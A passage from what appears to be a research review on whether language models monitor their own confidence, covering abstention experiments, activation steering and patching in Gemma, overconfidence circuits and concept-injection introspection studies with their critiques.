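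The prompt for this phase also makes a choice of 5 hard to interpret. It included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one, and an instruction to choose 5 if no option was clearly correct. GPT-4o could therefore have chosen 5 because it judged that none of the four options was right, which is a judgement about the options and not about its own knowledge. Low confidence in the first phase would predict that judgement as well. The same ambiguity arises with the monkeys, whose decline response might have meant "medium density".

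Kumaran and colleagues found that the relative probabilities of the four answers changed more between phases when the model went on to abstain than when it answered. They interpret this as the model reassessing its options when its confidence is low. But a warning that every option might be wrong could also have caused a reassessment.

### Changing the threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers used a prompt without that warning. They told the model to estimate privately the probability that its answer was correct, and to answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold T, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Otherwise the model was to choose 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for advice.

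GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less as its first-phase confidence rose, and the two effects were about equally strong. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. If GPT-4o followed the instruction exactly and its measured confidence matched its private estimate, T would equal C. At 80% confidence, however, the formula gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o was much more cautious than it should have been. The corresponding figure was 54% for Gemma 3 27B (2025), 67% for Qwen3-Next-80B (2025) and 76% for a DeepSeek-V3 model.

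This phase is better evidence that models use confidence, because the instruction refers to the model's chance of being right and the same confidence led to different choices at different thresholds. But the ability to use it depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

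Models do much worse when they have to work out the threshold themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a loss of λ points for an error. With confidence c, answering is worth c − λ(1 − c) on average, so a model should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence required to answer is 50% when the penalty λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100, but the models abstained about equally often at every penalty. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini (2025) stated an average confidence of 67%, but followed the rule, given its stated confidence, only 26% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) followed it 40% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) 18%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no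 difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. They point out that GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score would have been −0.09 instead of −0.54 if it had followed the rule. But it would have scored 0 by abstaining every time, so the improvement doesn't establish that its confidence was a good guide to which questions to skip. The models' failure to respond to penalties doesn't show that they lack a good signal, because it concerns policy, which Goldsmith and Koriat separate from monitoring.

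### Steering Gemma's confidence

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to show that confidence causes abstention. A language model processes text in layers, and the numbers it computes in each layer are called activations. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a chosen vector, or list of numbers, to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are accessible.

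To make the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could also have abstained, and calculated a margin for each:

m = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining

They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions with a large margin and subtracted the average over 25 questions with a small margin. Adding the resulting vector should make Gemma behave as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

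Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of the questions to 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them. Gemma was therefore not very good at choosing which questions to skip.

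Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate change. Steering might shift probability from abstaining to the answers, or it might alter Gemma's policy, meaning how likely it is to abstain at a given level of confidence. For each change, they multiplied steering's effect on it by its effect on abstention. The results were −0.55 for the shift in probability and −0.22 for the change in policy, out of a total effect of −0.82. They therefore attribute 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to policy.

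These percentages are not shares of a whole. A direct effect of −0.32 remains, and the three parts add up to −1.09. The researchers attribute that sum to the non-linear formula that relates the variables to the probability of abstaining.

A more serious problem is that the first intermediate change is almost the same thing as the decision. It is the change in the difference between the probability of abstaining and the probability of the best answer, and Gemma abstains exactly when the first probability is higher. If the vector represented general caution instead of confidence, steering towards caution would also raise the probability of abstaining and lower the probabilities of the answers, and the analysis would still attribute much of the effect to confidence.

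The way the researchers made the vector leaves the same ambiguity. The large-margin group had higher average confidence in the best answer than the small-margin group (0.64 versus 0.29), but it also had a lower average probability of abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27). The vector may therefore reflect an inclination to abstain as well as a lack of confidence in the answer.

The researchers derived the steering vector from the setting in which they would apply it, as experimenters usually do, because they wanted the confidence signal that was active while Gemma was deciding whether to abstain. They used only correct answers and balanced how often each of the four options was chosen, so that the vector would not reflect accuracy or option number. Including question difficulty in the mediation analysis left the result almost unchanged. But these precautions can't separate doubt about an answer from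 reluctance to give one.

A better test would use a vector made before the model is told about abstaining. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes such an experiment with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The vector came from activations just after Gemma had answered, and was related to the confidence it would state. Steering with this vector still changed how often Gemma later abstained. This makes it more likely that the link between confidence and abstention is causal, although it is unclear what Gemma's stated confidence represents.

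### The signal that predicts abstention

The first study contains a result that matters more for the functional definition than the steering does. After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probability did. But when the researchers used both to predict abstention in the second phase, stated confidence improved the prediction for every model:

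| Model | AUROC2 of answer probability | AUROC2 of stated confidence | Fit to abstention without stated confidence | Fit with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The last two columns give a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors are useless and 1 if they predict every abstention perfectly. Both columns include answer probability, question difficulty and the other controls. (The study also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's answer probabilities on a separate set of questions. The gap from 0.75 is too large to be chance, so the researchers probably calculated the two figures differently.)

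Under the functional definition, GPT-4o's answer probability is a fairly good monitor, while its stated confidence barely counts as one. But stated confidence contains information about what GPT-4o will do that answer probability lacks, so how well a signal separates right from wrong answers is a poor guide to how closely it is related to the model's behaviour.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence reflects a partly independent, second-order evaluation, though they accept that their results don't prove this. They also suggest that models can detect errors using information beyond their answer probabilities. In Fleming and Daw's model, the second sample of evidence contains its own information about the stimulus. A confidence signal based on that sample should therefore improve predictions of whether an answer is right, not only whether a language model will abstain.

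In Kumaran's later study, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to say "I don't know". For four models answering without written reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B), Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention for every model on both sets of questions, with a median area under the curve of 0.64. Its median area for predicting correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. The information that stated confidence added to answer probability was therefore about whether the model would commit to its answer, and hardly at all about whether the answer was right.

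The pattern held when Kumaran dropped the cautionary clause from the prompt, and also in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Across all eight models, stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, with an area under the curve 0.16 higher on average. For answer probability, the average difference was close to zero. Answer probability is a weaker standard of comparison in the reasoning models, because much of their uncertainty may arise during the reasoning and be gone by the time they answer.

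Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a report of how ready the model is to commit to an answer than as an estimate of whether the answer is correct. But it might be a bad estimate of correctness. If a model overestimates the chance that its answer is right, it will state higher confidence and be more willing to commit, but the answer will be no more likely to be right. The part of stated confidence that answer probability can't predict would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. He argues that random error in an estimate of correctness would predict neither abstention nor correctness, but that is true only if the error doesn't also affect the decision to abstain. The two steps were also similar, since the model saw its own answer both when it stated its confidence and when it decided whether to commit.

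On either interpretation, the model acts on something only loosely related to whether it is right. Kumaran could predict whether Gemma 4 would later abstain from activations recorded just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining, with an area under the curve of about 0.94. The same activations predicted correctness with an area of only about 0.66. Under the functional definition, the second figure would measure Gemma's monitoring, even though the first is much closer to describing what controls its behaviour.

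## How a language model produces a stated confidence

The abstention experiments show what a model's stated confidence predicts, but not how the model produces it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B (2025). They asked whether Gemma computes its confidence only when prompted to state it, or has already done so by the end of its answer. They also asked whether stated confidence only reflects how probable the words of the answer were, as it would on a first-order account.

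Gemma has 62 layers, and at each layer every token in the text has its own list of activations. An operation called attention carries information from a token's position to later positions, but not to earlier ones. The activations at the last position, after the final layer, determine which token the model writes next.

The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given in an earlier session. The prompt continued with a line break and instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". Gemma had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Its answers were right 77% of the time, and its ratings had an AUROC2 of 0.71.

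The line break comes before the instructions, so its activations cannot contain anything about the request for a rating. If they contain Gemma's confidence, Gemma computed it without being asked. If Gemma computes confidence only on request, it should do so at the final colon, by attending to the question and answer.

### Tracing the rating back to the answer

The researchers began with activation steering. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain", subtracted the average over 25 it had rated "No chance", and used the difference as a steering vector. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token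 just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers then used activation patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over many answers, which removed the information about the answer Gemma was rating, and its confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the rating comes directly from those activations.

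Gemma's activations at the line break carry information about confidence that still affects the rating when moved to a different question. The researchers swapped these activations between trials to test whether the line break held only a copy of the answer, from which Gemma would compute confidence later. Activations from a trial with a low confidence rating lowered the rating in a trial where it had been high, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between trials with similar ratings had less effect.

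Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions and counted how often the rating changed. They used the original prompt and a shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Attention blocked | Prompt | Ratings that changed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | Short | 10% |
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (a control) | Short | 10% |
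| From the final colon to the line break | Short | 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | Short | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the line break | Original | 20% |
| From all tokens to the answer | Original | 70% |
| From all tokens except the line break to the answer | Original | 40% |

The first two rows rule out that Gemma works out its confidence at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer. The next two suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues call this stored confidence the dominant source of the rating, though not the only one. Results from the original prompt support "dominant" less strongly. Four in five ratings stayed the same when no later token could use the line break, and 40% changed when the line break was the only route from the answer. Some of the information that doesn't pass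 through the line break probably travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions, which Gemma processes after the request has begun.

The patching and swapping results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) and for Magistral Small (2025), a model that reasons at length before it answers. In Magistral, though, averaging out the line break did not change the ratings, apparently because the written reasoning carried the same information.

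### More than the probability of the words

To test the first-order account, the researchers summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. The six measures explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable its words were.

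However, the extra information may not be about whether the answer is right. The average log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC2 of 0.75 versus 0.71). In Kumaran's later abstention study, the part of stated confidence that answer probability could not predict was unrelated to correctness.

The six measures may also miss some of the first-order signal. They cover only the words Gemma wrote, not how it divided the remaining probability among other possible answers. They also come from the session in which Gemma first answered, under a different prompt, and the prompt affects how well token probabilities separate right from wrong answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts, using five open models released between 2024 and 2026. The average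 AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

Kumaran and colleagues found more direct evidence at the colon just before the answer. The activations at this position determine the answer's first token, so on a first-order account, changing them should affect confidence. Steering, patching or averaging out these activations did not change Gemma's confidence ratings.

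The patching result is the least informative of the three. The researchers had also scrambled the answer, so restoring Gemma's prediction could hardly help without an intact answer to compare it with. Averaging out the activations is a better test because it left the answer intact, and the rating still did not change. But the answer was already printed in the prompt, so Gemma was not choosing an answer at that colon. The result suggests that Gemma's rating depends little on what it was about to say and much more on the finished answer.

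### Information about correctness that changes nothing

The researchers also trained probes, simple statistical models that predict from the activations at one position whether an answer is right. The probes succeeded at the line break, but also at the token after it and at a colon in the middle of the instructions. Steering at either of the last two positions had no effect on Gemma's ratings.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a similar separation. Even when they asked a model only for an answer, they could use a single direction in its activations to predict how often it would get that question right. The direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to this one, so moving the activations along one would barely change their position along the other.

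This is a serious problem for a definition based on discriminability alone. The token after the line break carries a signal that separates Gemma's right answers from its errors, so it meets the functional definition as fully as the line break does. By the same standard, Gemma contains a separate monitor at every position and layer where a probe succeeds, including places where changing the activations does not affect what it says. Researchers altered the activations in Gemma and observed no effect, whereas they could only infer from behaviour that the pigeons had a useful memory signal and did not use it. The probe's score also depends partly on the experimenter, who had to train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong.

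Requiring the signal to influence behaviour would exclude these idle copies, but proving that a signal has no influence is hard. Several positions may carry the same information, so that removing any one of them doesn't change behaviour. A follow-up study from the same group found this redundancy at the line break.

### Gemma as a judge of its own errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. Gemma said yes to 98% of its right answers but also to 68% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, its d' was 1.67, with a strong bias towards yes.

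About five in six of the answers it did reject were wrong (roughly 540 wrong and 110 right). The rats showed no clear sign that they could reject mainly wrong answers.

A first-order system can detect some of its errors on trivia questions, although the researchers argue that it could not detect any because it always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Trivia questions have many possible answers, so even the most probable one may be more likely wrong than right, as in the task with eight digits, and its probability can reveal this.

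The best evidence in either study for separate evaluation comes from which errors Gemma rejected. Among its wrong answers, average log-probability did not help predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). If Gemma had relied on the probability of its words, it should have rejected its least probable errors and accepted the others. Gemma rejected 32% of its errors and only 2% of its right answers, so its verdicts must contain information about correctness that average log-probability does not. Some other first-order measure might still explain these results.

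This counts for little under the functional definition. A yes-or-no verdict with these rates has an AUROC2 of 0.65, while the average log-probability of the same answers has an AUROC2 of 0.76. By that definition, the log-probability is the better monitor, even though only the verdict adds independent information.

Gemma's verdict was largely determined before the question asking for it. A probe on activations at the line break after the answer could predict which errors Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. Scrambling the answer lowered d' from 1.17 to 0.09 on the 1,000 questions used, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Averaging out the line break alone had no effect. But at layer 27, averaging out the last token of the answer left a d' of 0.82, and averaging out the line break as well left only 0.31, so the two positions evidently hold overlapping information.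 Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from it.

Gemma could then answer a second time, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers see this as a sign that evaluation gives the model access to knowledge it did not use the first time. However, they had forbidden reasoning in the first answer, and the second answers often included some, which could account for a gain of this size. They also found that activations at the line break weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.61), while Gemma's stated confidence and other visible signals did no better than chance.

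### Where inflated confidence comes from

Many models overstate their confidence so much that their ratings are not useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. The probes suggest that such models may have better information than their ratings reflect.

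In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of overconfidence in two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took confident wrong answers, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases in which the model's confidence fell sharply. By comparing activations before and after the replacement, they identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that pushed the rating up. They found mostly the same components with three different sets of questions.

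These components do not seem to check whether an answer is true. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers measured the model's preference for high confidence ratings over low ones, using the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered this preference by 8.5 points, and another correct name for the same thing lowered it by 8.2. A plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.7 and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. The preference fell because the new answer was not the one the model had given. The researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence, so this may not describe the model's ratings in general. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and a different set of components was responsible.

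The confidence components were also largely distinct from those that retrieve facts, with about three of the top ten in common. This complicates the argument for separate evaluation, because separate components can produce a confidence rating without access to any independent evidence about the answer. In these cases, the components appear mainly to favour whatever the model has already said.

Weakening the components brought the models' confidence ratings much closer to their accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.02. But lowering every rating of an overconfident model will narrow that gap, even if the new ratings are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

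### Its own answer or anyone's?

Kumaran and colleagues interpret both of their studies as evidence for a second-order system like Fleming and Daw's, in which confidence rests on partly separate evidence about a decision. The error-detection results support a separate evaluation, but they don't show that Gemma evaluates its own decision in particular. Gemma received the answer as text labelled as its own, so it may have evaluated the question and answer the same way it would have if the answer had come from anyone else.

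The researchers argue that supplying the answer makes no difference, since a model's activations depend only on the preceding tokens. This is true if those tokens are the same, but in the confidence study they differed because Gemma had written its answers under a prompt that began with the instructions about confidence. But the argument also implies that if Gemma's activations are identical whether it wrote the answer or someone else put the same words in the same place, Gemma has no further record of having chosen them.

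Kim and Kang's results fit this. They inserted answers into a prompt without saying who had written them and asked for a probability. When the inserted answer was the model's own, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any test. However, models gave their own mistakes 0.044 more confidence than another model's mistakes on the same questions. Because the answers were unlabelled, this was probably because the mistakes agreed with the models' existing beliefs.

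A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on whether the answer is labelled as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 27B stated 32 percentage points more confidence in an answer when it appeared as the model's own reply. For GPT-5.2 (2025), the difference was 11 points. For each question, the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's reply, including the three it would not have picked. The extra confidence therefore came from how the conversation presented the answer, not from any trace of having chosen it.

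In the error-detection study, the researchers also had Gemma judge wrong answers written by GPT-4o (2024), which the prompt called "the candidate's answer". On the same 1,929 questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors, 31% of GPT-4o's plausible substitutes, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. A cue to question difficulty could not produce these differences, because the questions were the same. Gemma may have accepted fewer of the substitutes because they were less convincing to it than its own mistakes, which it had found plausible enough to give. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts about the clearly wrong substitutes, with an AUROC of 0.84, so Gemma seems to use much the same process to judge both kinds of answer.

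A model could still have privileged access while judging text in this way, because it would be relying on its own knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for such access in three models from 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's as it processed the question. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's activations could be used to predict another's success. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations were about 5% better. On mathematics questions where the models differed, they were no better. This is modest evidence that a model's activations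 contain some information about what it knows that another model's do not. The probes used only the question, so the results don't show whether a model evaluates the way it reached an answer.

To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the text the same and vary the process that produced it. Suppose Gemma would normally name Canberra as the capital of Australia. The experimenter could alter its activations so that it answers "Sydney", then leave them altered while it rates that answer. In a comparison run with the same label and request, the experimenter would leave the activations alone and insert the word "Sydney". A third run, with an equally large alteration that didn't affect the answer, would show whether altering the activations changes the rating by itself. If Gemma gave "Sydney" the same rating however the word got there, its rating would be based on the text. If it gave a lower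 rating when the altered activations had produced the word, its confidence would depend on how it had reached the answer.

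## Language models asked to detect changes to their own activations

When Gemma rated its own answers, it may have relied only on the text in its context. To rule this out, some researchers have asked language models about their activations instead of the quality of their answers. In one kind of experiment, a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its activations. In another, researchers alter the activations and ask whether the model notices.

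### Predicting labels made from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted their method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and other models a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. To make the labels, they recorded the model's activations for each sentence at one layer, averaged them over the tokens to get a list of numbers h, and calculated

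score = w · h

Here w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score is how far h lies along it. Sentences with high scores got one label and those with low scores got the other. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence.

One was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which activations vary most between sentences, and each later one is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all earlier ones. The models' predictions improved with more examples. They were best for the moral direction and better for early principal components than for later ones, but well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models have a "metacognitive space", a small part of their own activations that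 they can monitor.

In their May 2026 critique *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which requires that a model cannot pass the test using cues in its input. The other is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation of another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

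Singh and colleagues first checked Ji-An's task for privileged access. They shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction in the activations that best fitted them, so the direction was real but no longer meant anything. The models' accuracy on this direction fell almost to the score they would have got by always giving the more common label. Singh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before processing it further. The classifier received only the average embedding for each sentence, which contains no information about word order. It still predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the models did, and the results for other components were similar.

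The result with shuffled labels is weak evidence by itself. Ji-An and colleagues claim only that models can monitor some directions, and meaningful ones best, so they would roughly expect models to fail on a meaningless direction. The classifier result is stronger evidence against their claim, because a model could evidently succeed on the first principal component by recognising words, and on the moral direction by judging whether the behaviour was moral.

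Privileged access needs a careful definition because, without outside interference, a model's activations follow entirely from its input and weights. Anyone with a copy of the model could recover every label by running it. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Ji-An's task fails this test because averaging embeddings takes far less computation than running the model.

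*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* has a similar problem. Its prompts contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by suggesting that Rome is the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the true and the contradicting answers appeared in the model's activations, sorted each measurement into three levels, and had the model predict the level from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For the strength of the true answer, the classifier predicted the correct level 50% of the time for Llama-3-70B (2024) and 57% for Gemma 3 27B (2025), while the models themselves were correct 46% and 48% of the time. This shows that the models' accuracy can be reached without information about any conflict between beliefs. It doesn't show that the models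 relied on the names, because the classifier had 450 training examples and the models had only 30.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* also presents causal evidence. Inserting activations that encoded the contradicting answer changed the model's reports, although the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that a model that was only computing something about the two names would also change its report, because the insertion would disturb that computation. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, including labeling a film review as positive, which nobody takes as evidence of introspection.

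Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to move their activations in a chosen direction, and the models could do so to some extent. However, the instruction was to imitate sentences with a given label, so the models may just have been preparing to write similar text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports tests with a target that an outside observer could not work out, and concludes that the earlier results could have a superficial explanation. The most recent evidence, from *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026), is slightly more favourable. Three of ten models showed small but significant control even when they had to write a fixed sentence.

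### Predicting one's own behaviour

Privileged access is easier to test by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well other models predict it. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with models released in 2024 and 2025. A model had to predict, without any written reasoning, things such as the fifth word of an answer it had not yet given or which side it would take in an ethical dilemma. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02).

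This is some evidence of privileged access, but it does not meet the second condition. A model could run through the start of its answer internally and read off the fifth word, just as someone can find out how a song continues by humming it. Song and colleagues add that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself.

Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o (2024) to make choices, such as which flat or refrigerator to pick, according to randomly chosen weights for five features. The model saw thousands of example choices but never the weights. When it was asked how much each feature mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that actually governed its choices. GPT-4o without this training could not guess the weights. But the training might also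 have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model could have recalled without observing any decision.

### Injecting concepts into Claude

Injection makes privileged access much easier to establish, because the activations no longer follow from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) used this method on the company's Claude models. He represented a concept such as "bread" by recording a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, added the resulting vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

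A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

He claims that this is a "functional" form of introspective awareness, which he stresses is highly unreliable. His definition has four criteria:

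1. Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state internally instead of just putting the state into words.

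The last criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because an injection makes "love" its most likely next word. Lindsey makes this kind of error less likely by asking the model whether there was an injected thought, since an injection that makes "bread" more likely does not in itself make "yes" more likely. He accepts that his evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect.

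Lindsey's controls rule out some simple explanations. The injections did not make Claude say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude might also have claimed to detect an injection to get a chance to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, so Lindsey tried a prompt that let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Claude still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. But its ability depended on the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injections produced an answer that suggested introspection.

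If a success counts as a "yes" and everything else as a "no", the 20% success rate with no false alarms gives an area under the curve of 0.60. This area measures how well Claude's reports separate altered trials from unaltered ones. It is not AUROC2, because Cacioli's definition concerns right and wrong answers. A model could detect every injection and still be unable to tell which of its trivia answers were wrong. It would then have privileged access to its activations but would not be monitoring itself under the functional definition.

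Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model evaluates its own decision. He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into Claude's activations at the earlier sentence, Claude more often said that it had meant to say it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

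The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so Claude's verdict must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This is better evidence that a model can use a record of what led to an answer than Gemma's confidence ratings are. But the injection might have worked by making "bread" seem relevant to the sentence, in which case Claude would have been judging whether the word fitted, not whether it had intended to say it.

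### Injected thoughts and obsessive prompts

On every trial with an injection, Claude's activations were both altered from outside and unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey's result cannot show which of these Claude detected. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt begins with about twenty lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every reply.

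Singh and colleagues could not test the models Lindsey used, so they tested open ones. Llama-3.1-70B (2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025) both reproduced his basic result, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both also reported injected thoughts after the obsessive prompt. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

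The results for other models and another wording of the question are less uniform. The table gives the share of trials on which each model reported an injection:

| Model | Options | Nothing done | Concept injected | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 2 | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 2 | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 2 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 3 | 12% | 40% | 17% |

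Gemma was more than four times as likely to report an injection after an obsessive prompt as after a real injection, which strongly supports the critique. But the mistake is understandable, because the experimenter had planted a concept through the prompt, and reporting an injection was the only one of the two available answers that could indicate this.

The last row is less favourable to the critique. With this wording, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection more than twice as often on trials with a real injection as on trials with only an obsessive prompt. It still often got the cause wrong, attributing 38% of the real injections to the prompt but only 28% of the obsessive prompts. However, it reported that nothing had happened on 55% of the trials with an obsessive prompt. If it was detecting anything unusual, as Singh and colleagues suggest, it should have reported something more often when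 the prompt contained twenty lines about an obsession with sushi.

Where the concept was injected may also have contributed to the confusion. Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength that gave the most correct answers for each model, and the layer for Llama-3.1-70B was 2 of 80. Activations that early still largely reflect the words of the prompt, so injecting a concept there may be much like adding a word. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1. At that depth, Claude could sometimes name an injected word and also copy the sentence it was reading without mixing them up, although Lindsey did not ask it where the word came from.

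Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Lindsey and Ji-An's group define their targets functionally. They object to the stronger reading that phrases like "introspective awareness" suggest, but do not conclude that models cannot introspect. Their acknowledgment is a little too generous, because Ji-An and colleagues say that their method separates first-order processes from the second-order ones that monitor them, and Lindsey's fourth criterion is close to the critics' own second condition. The two sides largely agree on that point, since Lindsey says he has not directly demonstrated a metacognitive representation.

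### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

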